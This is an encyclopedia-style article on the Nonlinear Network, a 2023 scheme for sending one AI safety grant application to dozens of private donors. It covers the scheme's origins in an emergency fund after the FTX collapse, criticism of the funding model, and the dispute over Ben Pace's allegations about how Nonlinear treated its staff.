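# The Nonlinear Network: one application to many AI safety donors

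## Nonlinear and its emergency grants after the FTX collapse

The Nonlinear Network was a way of raising money for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Nonlinear, a small organisation within effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers), opened it in April 2023 as an experiment. Anyone with a project could send in one application, which Nonlinear circulated to several dozen private donors. Each donor decided alone what to fund, whereas in a pooled fund donors combine their money and a few grantmakers decide for all of them. Nonlinear had come upon the method more or less by accident in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, its charitable fund stopped paying, and Nonlinear set up a small emergency fund for people who had been counting on the money.

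### Nonlinear before November 2022

Kat Woods announced the organisation in March 2021 as the Nonlinear Fund. She had previously worked in global health. According to the speaker biography in Foresight Institute's *Nonlinear Network Information Session*, she co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that had launched 18 charities, and Charity Science Health, which helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children in India. Foresight also describes the network there as its own initiative, which does not fit Nonlinear's announcement. Her co-founder at Nonlinear, Emerson Spartz, had started the digital media company Dose and worked part time while investing in start-ups. Drew Spartz later ran the organisation with them.

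In 2021, Nonlinear planned to have a research team look for the best ways to reduce the risk from AI, compare them in spreadsheets, and then get the most promising ones carried out. This could mean making an ordinary grant or issuing a request for proposals, in which a funder publishes an idea and invites people to bid for the money to carry it out. Woods argued that a foundation officer with a good idea has nobody to fund if no one is already working on it, but a public offer of, say, $200,000 may attract a team.

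Readers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, pointed out that neither founder had a background in technical AI safety research. Woods replied that Nonlinear would keep to non-technical projects for the time being, such as finding personal assistants for leading safety researchers. A board of advisers would vet the ideas. Under this plan Nonlinear would decide what to fund, whereas the later network left that decision to the donors.

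At first, a single donor paid for everything. Nonlinear received larger sums in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs an application and evaluation process for wealthy donors, lists $599,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn for general support of Nonlinear in its first round of that year. Only two organisations received more in that round. The FTX Future Fund gave $250,000, apparently in April. This figure is less well documented, but forum users quoted it from the fund's list of grants, and Nonlinear did not dispute it when asked. Nonlinear also said that Emerson Spartz gave a six-figure sum every year.

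Besides its plans for grants, Nonlinear ran several other programmes:

- The Nonlinear Library, begun in October 2021, uses text-to-speech software to turn posts from the EA Forum and its sister site LessWrong into podcast episodes. One episode is a synthetic reading of Robinson's *EV updates* (2023), about a legal settlement with FTX. The library spread ideas and gave nobody any money.
- Superlinear, a platform for prizes, did offer money, for work on problems set in advance.
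- Incubation meant starting projects in-house, so that Nonlinear supplied the people as well as the idea. It counted the library among the results, and dropped "Fund" from its name because it wanted to launch projects as well as pay for them.
- EA Houses, which Woods announced in April 2022, helped people find a place to stay with other effective altruists. It supplied introductions, and in that respect it is the nearest relative of the network.

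The amount Nonlinear had given away before the FTX crisis is hard to establish. A forum user who had found nothing about it on the website asked whether the original fund had made any grants or seeded any organisations. Nonlinear pointed to a basic list of projects and said it was preparing a fuller one.

### The FTX Future Fund and its grantees

The Future Fund was the part of FTX's charitable foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. When it opened in February 2022, its team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could manage up to $1 billion (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*). By mid-year they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76, worth about $20 million, for work on AI.

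Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000. Together these came to about $2 million, or roughly $17,000 each. Most of them came through regranting, in which the fund gave more than a hundred people budgets to award as grants, subject to a quick check. A grant of $17,000 probably supports one person for some months, so nearly half of the fund's grants went to recipients who could be in trouble within weeks if a payment failed to arrive. The big foundations might never have heard of these recipients.

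The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

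Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), the managing counsel of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, explained that a bankruptcy estate can claw back payments, demanding them from recipients to distribute among creditors. The estate would probably ask for some or all of the money paid in the 90 days before the filing, from about 11 August. It could also seek payments made up to two years before the filing, but only by arguing that FTX had moved assets out of its creditors' reach. Such claims are harder to prove and tend to target large or irregular transfers. ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, describes some grantees who had not received the money they were promised and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them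 to.

In November 2022, grantees could not know whether the FTX estate would claw back their money, but for most small grantees that danger now seems to have passed. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a follow-up from January 2025, the estate's deadline for claims against grantees was in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have sought an extension. Large recipients had a harder time. Robinson reported that Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist organisations, had paid the estate about $26.8 million.

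Any grantee with rent due needed money quickly. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was the obvious place to turn, but it had paused most of its grantmaking for the long-term future while it reconsidered its plans. It expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month, with exceptions for urgent requests that looked strong, especially small ones. It soon invited affected grantees to apply, but *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* offered no guarantee of funding and set a higher bar than before. It gave a timeline of up to six weeks for applications that weren't urgent, or longer for borderline cases.

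### The Nonlinear Emergency Fund

*Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) opened applications on Sunday 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing. Nonlinear offered bridge grants, small sums that keep a person or project going until a larger funder decides. Future Fund grantees could apply if less than $10,000 would substantially help them, and the form took under ten minutes. Nonlinear modelled the scheme on Fast Grants, which had got money to Covid researchers within days in 2020. *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary 7th Nov 13th Nov 22* (2022) originally listed only two sources of emergency funding, Nonlinear and a round of AI Safety Microgrants, and described both budgets as comparatively small.

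Nonlinear was itself a Future Fund grantee, so if it passed on FTX money, the recipients might one day have to return it. Nonlinear first told a questioner that the grants would come from its operating budget and that it would use none of the Future Fund's money. It then added a note to the announcement saying that the money would come from non-FTX funds, from its staff's own pockets, or from people earning to give, who take well-paid jobs so they can donate much of their income. It had not yet decided whether spending its own Future Fund grant would be ethical or legal. It had also spoken to lawyers and investors in distressed debt, which left it less worried than some forum users, especially about very small grants. The assurance about non-FTX money depended on Nonlinear keeping its accounts separate, which outsiders could not check.

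An intern who worked on the fund wrote that about 40 people had applied so far and that Nonlinear had approved roughly ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one needed it in less than three days. Woods followed up on the requests herself. As far as the intern knew, the grants had no conditions.

The fund grew beyond this because of Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Open Thread 250*, he asked potential donors to email him and warned the affected charities that he did not expect to fill "more than a few percent of the hole". Open Philanthropy had said that it could answer only donors who might give more than $250,000, so Alexander sent those donors there and everyone else to Nonlinear, which seemed to have no minimum. He told the people he sent to Nonlinear that he did not know it well and that some forum users had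 expressed concerns about it (an anonymous commenter under the fund's announcement had accused it of mistreating staff). A week later, in *Open Thread 251*, he wrote that he would do no more coordinating.

Nonlinear now had a pile of applications and a few dozen willing donors, many presumably too small for Open Philanthropy to deal with. It set up a shared workspace on Slack, a chat service, and put the applications of everyone who consented into Airtable, an online database, where about 30 donors could read them. The donors looked into the applicants and shared what they found. Some, including Alexander, read Nonlinear's recommendations and preferred to leave the decisions to Nonlinear, while others made their own choices. By Nonlinear's account, the donors gave roughly $500,000 in total, far more than it had expected.

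The $500,000 total is hard to reconcile with the original offer of grants under $10,000, since it would take more than 50 such grants and the intern had counted only about 40 applications. Either many more people applied later, or some donors gave more than Nonlinear had advertised. The second explanation seems more likely, at least in part, because donors who dealt directly with applicants had no reason to keep to Nonlinear's limit.

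### What sharing the applications added

This experience became Nonlinear's main argument for the network. Nonlinear wrote in 2023 that sharing the applications, rather than keeping them to itself, had possibly led to four times as many people receiving funding and ten times more donations.

If $500,000 is ten times what would otherwise have been granted, sharing brought in about $450,000 on top of the original $50,000. It is believable that Nonlinear could have spent $50,000 alone, since it had called its budget small and the sum would cover ten grants of $5,000. But ten times the money spread over four times the people makes the average grant two and a half times as large. Ten grants of $5,000 would have become forty grants of $12,500, which is above the advertised limit and would mean a grant for every one of the 40 or so applicants the intern had counted. This is possible, but nobody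 outside Nonlinear can check it, because Nonlinear didn't publish a list of grants, the number of recipients or an explanation of how it arrived at either multiple. The estimate is the organiser's own guess about its own project, made without a comparison group.

The guess also doesn't separate the effect of sharing applications from the effect of recruiting donors. In November 2022, Alexander found Nonlinear a few dozen donors, and Nonlinear showed them the applications. Donors who left the decisions to Nonlinear could have done so without opening the database, so their money is evidence for the value of recruiting donors but little evidence for the value of a pooled application. Sharing should be credited only with money from donors who chose projects themselves and would otherwise have given less or nothing. How the $500,000 divides between the two groups is unknown.

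The other donors might have given their money anyway, since they had already volunteered to help charities that FTX had let down. Some would probably have found another way to give, and some applicants another funder. Bastian Stern offered, on Open Philanthropy's behalf, to forward particular kinds of applications to anyone giving six figures or more, if the applicants agreed. Nonlinear gave the same access to people with less to give. The tenfold figure may be about right for the growth of Nonlinear's own small pot, but the gain for grantees as a whole was almost certainly smaller, because they could also apply elsewhere.

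Even so, half a million dollars was a respectable sum for emergency funding after the collapse. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162, about one and a half times as much, to help individual Future Fund grantees through career transitions. It also made grants to affected organisations, which it lists separately, whereas Nonlinear's total may include some organisations, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Nonlinear's total was about 0.4% of the $132 million that the Future Fund had handed out by mid-2022, but a quarter of the $2 million of that money that had gone out in grants of under $50,000.

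## How the 2023 round worked and what is known of its results

Nonlinear opened the round on 12 April 2023 with a post, *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2023). They wrote that they knew of "many valid critiques" of the idea but were keeping the post short so that they would actually publish it. They wanted to try the method they had found by accident in the emergency fund in ordinary times, with anyone working on AI safety. If it succeeded, they planned to extend it to other causes.

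### What applicants and donors had to do

Applicants could paste in an application they had already sent to another effective altruism funder, even if they were still waiting for an answer, or write a new one. Nonlinear accepted applications for technical research and for non-technical work such as forecasting or field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). When a reader asked whether people could apply for money to learn AI safety research skills, Nonlinear (2023) said they could. An undergraduate with some ideas about language models asked on LessWrong whether the grants were for people like him. Nonlinear replied that some of the donors preferred to fund individuals rather than organisations, and also advised him to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund that makes small grants.

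Applicants could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. The upper end looks optimistic, since a single request for $1 million would have been about twice what all the emergency fund's donors had given together. Some of the new donors may have been much richer, but Nonlinear didn't say how much they had to spend. Nonlinear later moved the deadline from 17 May to 24 May to accommodate the deadline of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

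Donors also had to apply to join, by 24 May. Soon afterwards, Nonlinear would give them access to a database of applications relevant to their interests, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), forecasting or long shots. A donor who liked a project could write to the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help, and the donor and applicant would settle the rest between themselves.

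Nonlinear told a LessWrong reader that it was making no funding decisions and only helped applicants and donors find each other. It didn't decide the grants, but it did choose which donors to admit and which applications were relevant to each. If it sorted an application badly, the one donor who would have liked it might never have seen it.

The arrangement saved applicants from having to find and write to dozens of private donors, most of whom don't advertise. Donors could also avoid searching for projects, listening to pitches and rejecting applicants directly. The drawback for applicants was that Nonlinear didn't promise them a reply, so someone who heard nothing couldn't tell whether 50 donors had read the proposal and disliked it or none had opened it.

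No one vetted the applications on behalf of all the donors, either. The emergency fund's donors had been able to use a shared Slack and Nonlinear's own recommendations, but Nonlinear announced neither for 2023. The comments under the announcement give some idea of what donors might have had to judge. One independent researcher wrote that he could make GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shut itself down every time, and that this essentially solved several of the central problems of alignment. He had sent in an application and wanted money for equipment to test the method on larger models. A specialist could probably have formed a view of this quite quickly, but a donor who made their money in finance would have needed to find a specialist.

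Nonlinear also did not publicly require donors to report what they gave, which is probably the main reason so little is known about the results.

### Whether good projects were going unfunded

Nonlinear gave two reasons for the network, both from its own conversations. Dozens of people who were earning to give had told it that they wanted to fund good AI safety projects but didn't know where to find them. Would-be applicants often knew of only one or two funders, and some believed it was "LTFF or bust" and gave up before they started.

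A reader on the EA Forum doubted that there was a gap to fill. Large funders had told this reader several times that everything in AI safety that should be funded already was, and that the real shortage was of good people. Open Philanthropy would surely be glad to fund anyone excellent, so why would the network's applicants have failed to get money elsewhere? (The reader was nevertheless in favour of having more funders with different strategies and different appetites for risk.)

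Woods replied mainly that judging such projects is like judging start-ups, not bridge-builders. A few experts can decide who should build bridges because engineers know why bridges stand up, but nobody really knows why start-ups succeed. Most of the companies backed by Y Combinator, perhaps the best-known start-up investor, don't work out. Y Combinator at least learns eventually which ones made money, while a charity may never learn whether it did any good. If Y Combinator misses plenty of good companies, Woods argued, large funders in effective altruism must miss even more good projects, and more evaluators would catch some of them.

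She added several other reasons:

- Donors have different values, and even utilitarians disagree among themselves about what to aim for.
- Someone who has spent a career in universities may be good at spotting academic talent and bad at spotting entrepreneurs, or the reverse.
- Applicants outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area find it harder to get money.
- Large funders often have no time for small grants.
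- Often only one person reads an application, and that person may be tired, hungry, biased or new to the subject.

Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of recognising a particular good project. If ten people judge it independently and any of them can fund it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 11% (0.8 to the power of ten), compared with 80% for a single evaluator. But if each evaluator also has a 5% chance of mistaking a weak project for a good one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will fund it. More evaluators therefore mean more grants of both kinds, which is an improvement only if missing a good project is much worse than funding a weak one. For small research grants, that seems plausible to many people in the field, at least where the weak project only wastes money and does no harm.

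The point about tired reviewers has a similar weakness. Having several reviewers makes a decision more reliable if somebody averages their scores, because some of the errors cancel. The network didn't average scores. A single keen donor was enough to get a project funded, and the keenest of 50 donors may well be the one who has overrated the project the most.

Woods also wrote that she had seen many people rejected who were doing good work or went on to do it anyway. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if nobody can tell which charitable projects succeed, it is hard to see how she could tell that these had. Those who went on to do the work also evidently managed without the grant. Nonlinear didn't say where its donors lived, and it found at least some of its applicants through two websites that the established funders' applicants also read.

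Nonlinear's own encouragement to applicants gave sceptics some support. It wrote that funders complained of receiving too few applications and that many funders, including the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, accepted more than half of them. If so, an ordinary applicant already had decent odds, and the field was short of applicants. But the acceptance rate doesn't cover people who never applied, and Nonlinear said it was worried about them. A simple form might have drawn some of them in. Inviting people to paste in applications they had already written would not have, since those people had found a funder to apply to.

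Another forum user's answer to the sceptic seems better than Woods's. The user argued that the problem was getting Open Philanthropy's money to individual grantees. Open Philanthropy had few staff and many large grants to manage, and the LTFF had similar problems. A small grant takes nearly as much work as a big one. If a grantmaker needs ten hours to look into any proposal, a $1 million grant gives out $100,000 per hour of work, while a $17,000 grant (about the average for the FTX Future Fund's smaller grants) gives out $1,700. Unusual projects also struggle to get funded, because a large funder has more to lose if one goes wrong. New projects without connections have trouble too, because each funder asks why the others haven't already funded them.

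The sceptic was probably right about established researchers and people the big funders already knew, but wrong about at least some small, unusual or unconnected projects. The Future Fund's regrantors had funded many small projects until November 2022, which makes a funding gap the following spring more likely.

Even if there was a gap, sharing applications with dozens of donors might be a poor way to close it. A third reader raised two worries about this, and nobody seems to have answered either. One was that applying to many funders takes up more of grantmakers' time, which was already scarce. To use invented figures, if 50 donors each spent 15 minutes on each of 100 applications, they would use 1,250 hours, whereas a single fund that spent three hours on each would use 300. Sorting the database by interest would reduce the donors' total a lot. People who earn to give also aren't professional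 grantmakers, so most of their hours would not have reduced the time professionals had.

The other worry was that a donor who knows that dozens of others have seen a project may leave it to them and save the money for someone with fewer options. This is more serious because it directly weakens the argument for having many donors evaluate each project. If the presence of nine others cuts each donor's chance of funding a good project from 20% to 2%, the project goes unfunded about 82% of the time, compared with 80% for a single evaluator who felt responsible for it. The real effect was surely smaller, but nobody measured it. Funders could also keep waiting for one another inside the network, each wondering why the others had held back.

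### Gabriel Mukobi's application

Public documents cover most of what happened to one application, Gabriel Mukobi's. Mukobi was a computer science student at Stanford, about to begin a master's degree, and led the university's AI alignment group. Someone from Manifund, a grants platform that gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each in 2023, interviewed him about the application. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company linked to Manifund, keeps the rough, undated interview notes online.

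By then Mukobi had a summer project in mind, on evaluating AI models, but he hadn't thought much about how to pay for it. It needed a nontrivial amount of computing, and Nonlinear's deadline happened to fall as he was starting to look for money. He had recently passed the call for applications on to his own community and thought he should try it himself. The form looked simple, and he liked the prospect of meeting a more diverse range of funders. He seems to have meant that it wouldn't be up to a few big players with strong opinions to decide what was worth funding.

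He spent about 20 hours planning the project and less than one hour on the budget. This is a reasonable way for a researcher to divide his time and a point in favour of a short application form, though he would presumably have needed most of the 20 hours even if he hadn't applied.

Mukobi was new to asking for research money, but the established funders already knew him. He was living on an Open Philanthropy grant for field-building, and before that he had received one from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a pooled fund for such work. Even so, he told the interviewer that it wasn't clear who all the funders were. This supports Nonlinear's claim about applicants fairly well, because a newcomer elsewhere was unlikely to be able to list the funders if a well-connected organiser at Stanford couldn't.

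The interview notes also mention possible funding from the lab of David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, or from an OpenAI grant programme. The interviewer recognised that this might make a Manifund grant less valuable. The notes end with an empty section for reasons to make a grant.

In a comment on his Manifund profile, Mukobi gives thanks for a grant and says he is changing the project slightly. He had wanted to build a frightening demonstration of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. He would now start with a version of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, in which language models could all do well by cooperating. In the ordinary game, one player's gain is another's loss. In another comment from about the same time, he says he can fund the project with money from Krueger's lab, which he is working with. He adds that he will not withdraw the Manifund money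 and tells funders to consider other projects.

So it looks as though someone on Manifund offered Mukobi a grant that he never drew, and Krueger's lab paid instead. The two comments are almost certainly about the same project, although the profile doesn't show the project's title, the amount or who made the offer. About three months later he was seeking funds on Manifund again, but he said this was for his next set of projects. A more recent, undated comment includes thanks to an Austin, presumably Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen, and may relate to that later request.

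The summer's work probably became *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a paper that Mukobi, Erlebach, Lauffer and other co-authors presented at a NeurIPS workshop that year. The paper describes a test of cooperation between language models. Its subject and timing match what Mukobi had described on Manifund.

Mukobi sent in one application, and a funder he might not otherwise have approached took an interest, apparently because of it. This is what Nonlinear intended the network to do. But he received no money from the offer, and the research went ahead anyway, much as the sceptic on the EA Forum would have predicted. The case would count as a success in a tally of offers but would add nothing to a total of money spent. One case can't show how common this was, and this one is unusual because Manifund makes its grants in public, which most private donors don't do.

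### What Nonlinear made public afterwards

The only figure Nonlinear published for the round is the number of donors. It gave about 30 on LessWrong and about 50 on the EA Forum, presumably because it updated the EA Forum post as more donors joined. Most of the original 30 may have come from the emergency fund, which had about as many donors. Nonlinear didn't name the round's donors, but Manifund seems to have been one, since its interviewer asked Mukobi why he had applied through Nonlinear.

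Donors probably got to see the applications. When a forum user asked for an update, Nonlinear replied that it aimed to send them out within 48 hours. There is no known record of what followed, nor any known count of applications, list of grants or total of the money given.

The only public verdict on the round is in Foresight Institute's summary of a talk that Woods gave for the institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. The summary describes the first funding round as successful but gives no figures. The recording page for the talk has no date, and no recording has turned up. The description may reflect Woods's own opinion or the enthusiasm of whoever wrote the summary. The summary wasn't carefully written, since it is wrong about whose initiative the network was.

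Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) shows that reporting on the network would have taken little work. Within a few months of opening its own AI safety grant programme in August 2023, Foresight published the approximate number of applications (more than 50), the number of grants approved so far (two), the recipients' names, the amounts ($52,682 and $70,000) and a short description of each project. This was easier for Foresight because it made the grants itself, whereas Nonlinear would have had to ask its donors about theirs. But Nonlinear could have counted the applications in its own database.

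According to Foresight's summary, Woods also spoke about future rounds with matching and quadratic funding. In matching, a large donor promises to add to what other people give to a project, for instance a dollar for every dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which the funder of a grant round commits to match outside donations to a recipient at some rate. Matching might have made the network's donors less likely to wait for one another, because holding back would have left the matching money unclaimed.

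Quadratic funding is a form of matching that favours projects with many supporters. The organiser takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds the roots together and squares the result. This gives the total the project should receive, and a central pot covers the difference between that total and what the donors gave. If nine people give $100 each, the roots add up to 90 and the total is $8,100, of which the pot pays $7,200. If one person gives $900, the root is 30, the total is $900 and the pot pays nothing. (When the pot is too small, the organiser scales all the payments down.)

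Both ideas would have required someone to provide a central pool of money and Nonlinear to record who gave what to whom, which it seems not to have done in 2023. Quadratic funding also conflicts with Woods's case for having many evaluators. She wanted a project that most people had overlooked to get its money from the one donor who saw its promise, but the quadratic formula would give that project nothing extra.

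There is no sign that Nonlinear tried either of them. Under the announcement on LessWrong, a reader asked whether the network would run again, and by May 2024 nobody had answered. No announcement of a second round or of the planned extension to other causes has turned up. Nonlinear had made that extension depend on success, so its absence is evidence against the cheerful summary of Woods's talk. The evidence is weak, because the accusations against Nonlinear that year could have ended the network however well the first round had gone.

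## The accusations against Nonlinear and their effect on the network

The accusations against Nonlinear predated the network. They first appeared publicly in November 2022, in the comments under *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, so anyone who looked Nonlinear up in April 2023 could find them. Most of the dispute was about how Nonlinear had treated its staff. Applicants and donors were more narrowly concerned with whether Nonlinear would pass applications on honestly and keep what it learned from them confidential.

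### The anonymous comment of November 2022

An anonymous commenter, relying on accounts from people around Nonlinear, alleged that Woods and Emerson Spartz had mistreated employees and interns and had not always given them the promised pay and mentoring. The commenter also said that a group had quit over this in July 2022 and that some people were afraid of Spartz finding out they had criticised him.

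Nonlinear replied that only two people had left, in June, and that bank records would show it had paid them what it had promised. Its internships were unpaid, but it had said so in its advertisements. It believed that one unhappy former employee had spread many of the accusations, and that people repeating them made the complaints look more numerous than they were. It offered to show its evidence to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose community health team deals with such complaints.

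Several people vouched for the founders, including a current intern and someone who had worked closely with Woods for about a year at Charity Science Health. They described their own experiences, which could have been good even if other people's were bad.

The anonymous author later added a note saying that the comment was gossip without hard evidence, but that they still thought it was basically accurate. The author added that readers could reasonably still consider Nonlinear for emergency funding, although the author would not apply. This seems sensible, because someone with rent due risked little by filling in a ten-minute form, and much less than someone considering a job at Nonlinear.

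Another commenter argued that organisations serving the whole effective altruism movement tend to be natural monopolies, and that Nonlinear might hold such a position without having achieved much. This worry applies better to the network than to the emergency fund. A donor network is somewhat like a natural monopoly, because having more donors attracts more applicants, and vice versa. Applicants and donors who distrust Nonlinear may therefore not have an equally good alternative.

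### Reactions to the network in April 2023

When the network opened, a LessWrong reader called it a good idea but would not trust Nonlinear to run it. The reader cited the November comments and some harsh Glassdoor reviews by staff of Dose, Emerson Spartz's former company. Dose's chief executive had a 0% approval rating on the site.

Nonlinear answered that it was only connecting people. It added that the EA Forum's moderators had since banned two users for creating about eight fake accounts, which might have made the accusations look more widely shared than they were. It also pointed out that Spartz had left Dose in early 2017 and that the 0% rating belonged to his successor. The critic then corrected the comment, conceded that part of it had been misleading, and said the criticisms were reduced but not eliminated.

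The two sides then argued about the older reviews. Nonlinear calculated that 27 reviews from Spartz's time averaged 3.9 out of 5, somewhat above what it believed was the site's average. Another commenter quoted a review alleging that management had commissioned the favourable ones. Either way, employees' opinions of a media company before 2017 are weak evidence of how its founder would handle grant applications in 2023.

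Another commenter wanted to apply for funding but did not want the application to depend on an organisation whose reputation was in question. The commenter asked whether Nonlinear could build a tool that outsiders could check mechanically, perhaps with open-source code, so that Nonlinear could not interfere with who applied to whom. Nonlinear seems not to have answered. The commenter later reported hearing more negative things and advised others to drop the connection unless Nonlinear could show that it was unable to do harm.

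Nonlinear could have offered a partial version with little effort by showing every donor the whole database, letting donors filter it themselves, and telling each applicant how many donors had opened the application. Giving only a count would have kept the donors' names private. Publishing the code would have helped less, since Nonlinear could still have turned donors away or recommended projects in private messages.

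### Pace's investigation and Nonlinear's reply

By then Ben Pace was already investigating Nonlinear. He had managed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in effective altruism and AI safety, and had heard complaints about Nonlinear when Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit. He questioned Woods on 7 March 2023, five weeks before the network opened, and his investigation continued throughout the application period.

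Pace's *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) appeared on 7 September. He had interviewed 10 to 15 people but relied mainly on two former employees who had lived and travelled with the founders, and whom he called Alice and Chloe. He reported that they had no legal employment and received $1,000 a month plus living costs, and that the founders had intimidated them into keeping quiet afterwards. By his account, Woods also told him that she expected an understanding with employees that neither side would speak badly of the other. He recommended that professional communities exclude Nonlinear. In a later correction, Pace clarified that his reports of intimidation were about Woods and Emerson Spartz, not Drew Spartz.

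The claim about intimidation matters more for the network than the claims about pay. If Nonlinear treated an applicant unfairly, no one else would know unless the applicant was willing to complain. If Pace was right that people were afraid to criticise Nonlinear, the lack of public complaints from applicants is weaker evidence that Nonlinear treated them fairly.

Pace also wrote that if he gave Nonlinear money for any project, including regranting, he would think it quite plausible (more than 20%) that it had spent the money on something else. He would also worry about any project that relied on its accounting. However, he introduced that part of his post by saying that he hadn't found time to write much and would just pass on his impressions, and he gave no example there of this happening to a donor. His estimate also applies only to money that Nonlinear held, and donors in the network could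 pay applicants directly.

*Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), the organisation's full reply, came out on 12 December with an appendix of about 200 pages. Nonlinear called the accusations almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. It said it had a written contract with Chloe and recordings of her job interviews, and that it had told her from the start that she would get living expenses and a $1,000 stipend. It also said it had paid Alice on time and later let her choose her own salary. It said that, to the best of its knowledge, its accounts met all legal and practical requirements, and that bookkeeping had been part of Chloe's job. It noted that only two of its 21 employees had made these complaints, and said it would no longer live with employees or pay them in living expenses plus a stipend.

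One disagreement was about project money. Alice told Pace that she had expected to control the funds raised for a project she was developing at Nonlinear, and that she quit when she learned the money would stay in Nonlinear's account. Nonlinear replied that she had always been a project manager under it, had almost complete control of a budget of about $240,000, and knew that the money was not hers. Such disputes can arise whenever one organisation holds money for someone else's project. Nonlinear had little need to do this in the network.

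The reply may also have worried some applicants because it disclosed a good deal about the private lives of the two former employees. Nonlinear used their pseudonyms, held back some details, and argued that readers needed the private information it published to understand why the two had felt mistreated. Applicants might still have wondered what Nonlinear would do with their confidential material after a falling-out.

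### Criticism of the investigation

Pace had stated at the top of his post that much of his information came from a search for negative information. In December, a critic who had never heard of Nonlinear before argued that this disclaimer did not excuse the post's errors. Pace and his colleagues at Lightcone had worked on the case for about six months but gave Nonlinear less than a week's notice that they meant to publish. They spoke to the founders for three hours and refused to give them another week to assemble evidence. Another person who had seen a draft warned them of mistakes and, two hours before publication, sent message records to dispute one claim, but they decided it was too late to change it. After publishing, Pace paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each, which he had disclosed in the post.

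Lightcone said in its defence that its sources feared retaliation and had been counting on the agreed date. Nonlinear had also threatened to sue if it did not get the extra week, which many readers took as a sign that the fear was justified. Nonlinear said it had made the threat only because nothing else had worked, and it later decided not to sue. The critic put an anonymised version of the case, drafted with one of Pace's colleagues, to three journalists, two of whom employed the critic. One would have delayed publication. The others said, more or less, that it depended on the circumstances, though one of them added that she would never let a deadline push her into publishing a story she wasn't happy with. A member of Pace's team replied that the critic had not shown them the criticism in advance either, and that they could have disproved one or two of its claims.

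The criticism considerably weakens some of Pace's specific claims. He wrote, for example, that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubation programme, but Nonlinear counted six others, and he could have settled this with one question. The criticism has less effect on the claim that two employees left unhappy and afraid, which depends on what happened between a few people living in one house. Joel Becker also noted, in a comment on Pace's post, that the selection of stories could have favoured Nonlinear, since Pace had reason to leave out bad stories that he could not support well. There is no known independent finding on whether the founders intimidated anyone or whether their terms of employment were fair. Neither side seems to have produced direct evidence about how Nonlinear handled other people's grant applications.

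### What a go-between controls

Nonlinear's defence in April 2023, that it made no funding decisions, is about half right. A fund can misspend a donation or turn someone down out of spite, and Nonlinear's role in the network gave it little chance to do the first. But it could still do a lot to an application without rejecting it:

- It admitted the donors, so it could keep out anyone who had criticised it.
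- Because it sorted the applications, it could bury one without telling anybody.
- It saw applicants' plans and budgets. Nonlinear also started projects of its own and raised money for them, so it was learning about possible competitors and meeting the donors they hoped to reach.
- Its opinion could decide a grant if donors deferred to it, as some of the emergency fund's had done.

There is no evidence that Nonlinear abused any of these powers, but an applicant would have had trouble noticing if it had. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams, seems to have applied to the network. In 2024, one of the camp's organisers wrote in the comments on *Funding Case AI Safety Camp 10*, an appeal for money to run the next camp, that they did not know which of the network's donors, if any, had evaluated the camp or why those donors had declined. The organiser guessed that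 most of the donors had little to spend. The cheapest version of the camp would have cost $58,000.

How much this matters depends on where else the applicant has sought funding. Someone who has also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund loses little if Nonlinear keeps their application from donors, though a breach of confidentiality would be just as bad. An applicant who is relying entirely on the network needs to trust it nearly as much as they would trust a fund.

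The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund supported a project connected with Nonlinear without having to settle whether the accusations were true. Before Pace published his post, it granted $73,000 to a hiring agency that Nonlinear was incubating. The community health team had heard some of the complaints but did not advise against the grant, partly because three other people were running the project. The team asked for a contract setting out who was responsible for what, and the fund paid the agency directly.

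### Whether the dispute ended the network

The accusations don't seem to have stopped the network from growing at first, since Nonlinear's count of donors apparently rose from about 30 to about 50. The network also seems to have continued after Pace's post. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders that was current in early 2026, lists the network as closed but dates its last round to 2024. If that date is right, Nonlinear ran another round at least several months after the post.

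The only source for the date is one line in a directory, which may be a mistake, and no announcement or results confirm it. The exchange about AI Safety Camp supports the date slightly. The person who asked the organisers where they had applied knew of three funding options: Nonlinear, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. At least one reader therefore still thought of the network as a source of funding, though this person may have been remembering the 2023 round.

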